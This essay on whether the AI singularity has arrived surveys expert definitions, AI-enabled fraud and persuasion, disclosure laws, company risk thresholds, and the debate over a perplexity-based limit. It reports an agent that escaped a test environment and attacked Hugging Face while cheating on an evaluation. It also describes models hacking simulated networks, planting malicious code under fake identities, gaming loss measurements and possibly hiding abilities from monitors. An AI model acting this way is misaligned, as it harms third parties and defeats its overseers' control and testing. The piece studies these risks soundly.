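History may provide two examples of enormous changes with no exact date. Sandberg describes Robin Hanson's finding that the world economy has grown in three main stages, doubling about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Both changes made growth more than a hundred times faster, and they remain enormous however one draws the graph, even though nobody can say in which year farming or industry began. The singularity could be a third change of this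 kind.

Predicting such a change from a curve is much harder than recognising one afterwards. Sandberg warns that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one, and notes that population stopped following the fitted curve after 1970. Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown as a sign that the transition has started. They may be right, but the data would look much the same if the old trend had simply ended.

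### Has the singularity begun?

In February 2025, Klainerman recounts, Elon Musk declared, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon". By July 2026 both men said the world was inside the singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their remarks followed an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. In May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had spoken more cautiously of standing in the foothills of the singularity, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed such talk as speculation.

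Altman's event horizon metaphor implies a point of no return, but he doesn't say what people could have reversed before June 2025 and can't reverse now. His essay also says that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". That can be consistent with the metaphor, since a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon.

News reports of his July interview supplied definitions of their own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026), the singularity is the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. In Zahn (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, it is the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. The experts who responded used still other tests. One of them, Szczerba, appears in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

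| Who | What they look for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | A gradual change in which AI helps to improve AI | Under way |
| Yaniv Romano, Technion | AI that solves problems people can't | Possibly reached |
| Szczerba | A runaway cycle beyond human control | No evidence of it |
| Riemer and Peter | Machines that exceed people and keep improving themselves | Neither has happened |
| Brian Jackson, Info-Tech Research Group | AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and sustains itself | Not reached |
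| Klainerman | Self-improvement that continues without people | Not shown |

Much of this disagreement is about the word "singularity", since the two sides describe nearly the same facts and one of them calls those facts the singularity. Szczerba says Altman may be right that a "gentler singularity" has begun, and denies only that there is a runaway cycle. Riemer and Peter argue that a model's internal numbers stay fixed while people use it, so the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and that people start every training run. But they accept that models generate training data and write code for AI systems. Altman concedes that today's AI does not rewrite itself autonomously and calls the present process a "larval version" of self-improvement.

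Riemer and Peter say the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge, but Sandberg's list makes that hard to accept. Their two objections are also hard to reconcile. If there is no single scale of intelligence, it is neither true nor false that machines have exceeded human intelligence, so half of their definition can never apply. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require a model to change itself while running. In Good's account, each machine designs a better successor, and could itself remain unchanged.

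Even "self-improvement" covers several different achievements. Klainerman distinguishes AlphaZero, which got better at chess and Go by playing against itself within a framework that people designed, from two later systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own software for writing code, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. Whether we have passed the threshold depends on whether any of these achievements is enough or all AI research must run without people.

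There are factual disputes too. Klainerman expects people to supply the new ideas behind major advances in AI for the foreseeable future, while Altman thinks AI might soon allow a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. What happens in the laboratories could show that one of them is wrong, whether or not anyone calls the result a singularity. van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reports on two South African experts who accept the same test but reach opposite verdicts, so their disagreement isn't only about what the word means.

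Evidence can't settle the question for people who use different tests. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, points to one week in late November when a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and two companies announced rival proofs of another famous conjecture five hours apart. That is strong evidence by Romano's test, at least in mathematics, but hardly evidence at all by Jackson's, because a machine can prove a theorem without choosing its own goals or escaping anyone's control. Altman's gradual version is the hardest to test because he expects wonders to become routine, so an uneventful year would fit it as well as an astonishing one.

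## Which dangers depend on this threshold?

People who disagree about whether the singularity has begun may still agree on what could go wrong. Some harms, such as a romance scam run by a chatbot, require a machine to pass as human, but others, such as a break-in to a company's network, do not, and these others include most of the gravest dangers.

### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that passing as human is dangerous in itself. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a May 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he compared machines that pose as people to forged money. A forged banknote harms more than the person who accepts it, because once forgeries are common, everyone has to doubt every note. Dennett feared that fake people would damage conversation in the same way, and with it the trust that democracy needs. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".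 He wanted laws against making fake people or passing them on, and a watermark like the pattern that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes.

Dennett's argument doesn't require the machines to be as intelligent as people. His comparison with counterfeit money only partly holds. A forged note is worthless however well it is made, while a sound argument or a correct medical answer is just as good if a machine wrote it. The argument is strongest when it matters who is speaking, as with a witness, a friend or a relative who asks for money.

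People can also be harmed when machines pass as human. Each time a judge in Jones and Bergen's experiments picked GPT-4.5 as the human, they also mistook a real person for a machine. Outside the laboratory, that person might be a customer whose bank refuses to believe they are human.

### Fraud starts below the threshold

Fraud is the most obvious danger that depends on imitation. In a 2024 experiment, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to volunteers. Of those who received emails that AI had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. For ordinary spam, the share was 12%. The experiment had only 101 participants, split among four kinds of email, so the tie between AI and experts is only approximate, but both did much better than spam.

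Longer deceptions also seem to work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with human operators in week-long text conversations like those romance scammers use. Of the people who talked to the model, 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% of those who talked to the human operators. The study was small, but its conversations lasted much longer than any Turing test that a machine has passed.

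People can tell speech systems from humans in conversation, but a cloned voice can be convincing in a short clip. Sarah Barrington and colleagues found in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised clones as artificial only about 60% of the time. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which, according to police, all the other participants were fake.

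A fraudster doesn't need a machine that can pass a Turing test. If a program contacts a million people and 99 in 100 see through it immediately, it still fools 10,000, and sending more messages costs very little. The harm depends on both the number of people the program contacts and the share it deceives, so it grows gradually and doesn't jump when judges' accuracy falls to 50%.

### Persuasion without disguise

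The evidence suggests that mass persuasion by AI often doesn't require the AI to pass as human. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where they differed. Yet participants who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three-quarters of the time.

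Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether disclosing AI authorship changes how persuasive a message is. They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on public policy and told some of them that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. In a British experiment with nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

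Passing as human does matter when a message depends on how many people seem to support it. A thousand posts in favour of a policy look like evidence of public opinion, but not to readers who know that one program wrote them all.

### Laws that require disclosure

Several governments now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, or with something that AI made.

| Law | Main duty | Applies from |
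|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | 1 July 2019 |
| China's labelling measures | Online services must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video | 1 September 2025 |
| New York's AI companion law | Companion chatbots must identify themselves at the start and every three hours in long conversations | 5 November 2025 |
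| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators must disclose the AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and users of deepfakes must disclose them | 2 August 2026 |

The European law and the newer Californian one use a test close to the weak reading of the indistinguishability criterion. They require disclosure only where an ordinary person could mistake the machine for a human, so they cover more machines as machines become more convincing. The laws address Dennett's worry about trust better than fraud or persuasion, because criminals will ignore them and the labelling experiment suggests that people who read the disclosure may be just as easy to persuade.

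### Breaking into a network

One of the most alarming test results of 2026 had nothing to do with whether AI seems human. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes attacks on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, although its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

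*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use it to break into a real company. There was still a large increase in ability within a few months. Conversation tests probably wouldn't have revealed it beforehand, because models had been passing short ones for more than a year.

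Some cyberattacks do involve posing as a person. In other tests by the institute, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source software projects. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations. But a stranger who offers code to a project may need only a plausible name and a few polite messages, which is much easier than passing as human under questioning.

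### Weapons and loss of control

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon knows that it is a machine and cares only whether its advice works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a way to measure this. Novices try to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

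Loss of control over self-improving machines doesn't depend on conversation either, because an intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing AI. The agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face didn't need to persuade anyone that they were human. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

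Passing as human might still help a machine survive after it had escaped, even if imitation played no part in the escape. Axios also describes a scenario from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money and buy their own computing power. Such an agent might have to rent servers from, or hire, people who would refuse to deal with a machine.

### False alarms and false comfort

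Using a single threshold for all these dangers would lead people to raise false alarms about some and miss others. If people had treated passing as human as a sign of every danger, they would have raised the alarm in 2025, when GPT-4.5 passed with the help of a persona prompt. That prompt gave it no new ability to attack a network or design a weapon.

False comfort is probably worse than false alarm. A model can attack a network by typing commands even if listeners would recognise its voice at once as artificial. The strong reading would be even less useful as a warning, because governments that waited for perfect imitation might not act until long after the danger had arrived, or might never act.

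### A threshold for each ability

AI developers mostly set separate thresholds for different dangers. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, they specify in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The wording differs between companies, as in the 2025 versions of three companies' policies.

| Company | A threshold for weapons | A threshold for AI research |
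|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company |
| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with few or moderate resources enough to cause severe additional harm | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

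The weapons thresholds are fairly similar, but the research thresholds are not. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold by giving each researcher excellent assistance, yet fall short of Google's because it couldn't replace a whole team. All three companies also had to interpret words such as "meaningful" or "significantly" for themselves, so they could choose a convenient interpretation when a product is ready to launch.

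OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed more about persuasion. OpenAI removed it from the abilities its framework tracks in April 2025 and left it to other policies, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. But that threshold is about changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so a model could reach it while admitting to being a machine.

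### OpenAI's proposed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also proposed a general limit on AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: the limits should evolve, and going beyond each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

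The suggested measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is also called pretraining loss, because it measures what a model has learned from its first stage of training, on huge amounts of text. For both perplexity and loss, a lower value means better predictions.

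In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for this measure. He says that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. He expects further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He also expects models to become harder to monitor. Developers would therefore agree not to cross a limit until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

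At the current pace, models would cross the window that Pachocki names in about seven weeks. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the earlier rate, crossing the window, which is 0.02 wide, would have taken 11 months. The faster fall doesn't mean that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast, because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI capability has units of constant size.

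Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh but has some basis, because Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### What perplexity has to do with imitation

Perplexity is closely related to the indistinguishability criterion. On average, a model's log-perplexity on human writing is the unpredictability of the writing itself plus an excess caused by the model's errors. The excess is zero only if the model gives every passage the same probability that people do. Such a model would write each passage as often as people do, so the distance d would be zero and no judge could do better than guessing.

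Pinsker's inequality covers models that fall short of this. If the excess for a whole passage is D, then d is at most √(D/2). An excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens, so d is at most 0.22 and the best possible judge is right at most 61% of the time. Over 10,000 tokens, the inequality gives no useful limit.

Nobody knows how unpredictable human writing is, or therefore how far a model is from the floor. Pachocki accepts this as one of the measure's weaknesses. The floor also concerns the raw model's imitation of a particular kind of text, which in OpenAI's measurements was its own computer code. Later training turns the raw model into an assistant that no longer tries to continue a text as its author would.

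Perplexity is also an odd way to measure how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure machines overtook people years ago, when those machines could do very little of what people can, so human performance is not a natural place to set a limit.

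### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code and get feedback on the results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5, which passed as human, has a lower loss than the later reasoning model o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more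 capable o3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds an even longer gap in the same data, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity despite being released almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect may be smaller still, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more effort into the second.

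Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a developer trains a model to reserve 10% of its probability for a nonsense symbol that never appears in real text. Every correct token then gets only 90% of the probability it would have had, which adds about 0.105 to log-perplexity and cancels out eight months of progress at the 2026 rate. The developer can block the symbol whenever anyone uses the model, so the model performs as well as before. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

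Honest companies can get misleading numbers too. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token with a probability of one in four, while another splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one in two. Both give the whole word the same probability, but their perplexities are 4 and 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to a limit. This problem is easier to fix than deliberate cheating, and Ivanov's calculation already corrects for it.

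Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project accept many of these criticisms but still favour a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that even a temporary delay would provide more time, and that companies could amend an imperfect standard later. Their greater worry is that researchers would go on discovering better training methods during the delay without using them, so progress could jump most of the way back to the old trend if the limit were lifted or a company broke it. They also think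 that reinforcement learning on today's models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more intelligent successors despite the limit. They would therefore restrict research on training methods as well.

Kaplan proposes to track three measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly plans to track how much of the work of developing models AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measures relate more directly to the dangers than perplexity or conversation does. The ability to evade monitoring may be the hardest to measure, because a model with that ability might hide it during the test, as Turing's machine hid its skill at arithmetic.
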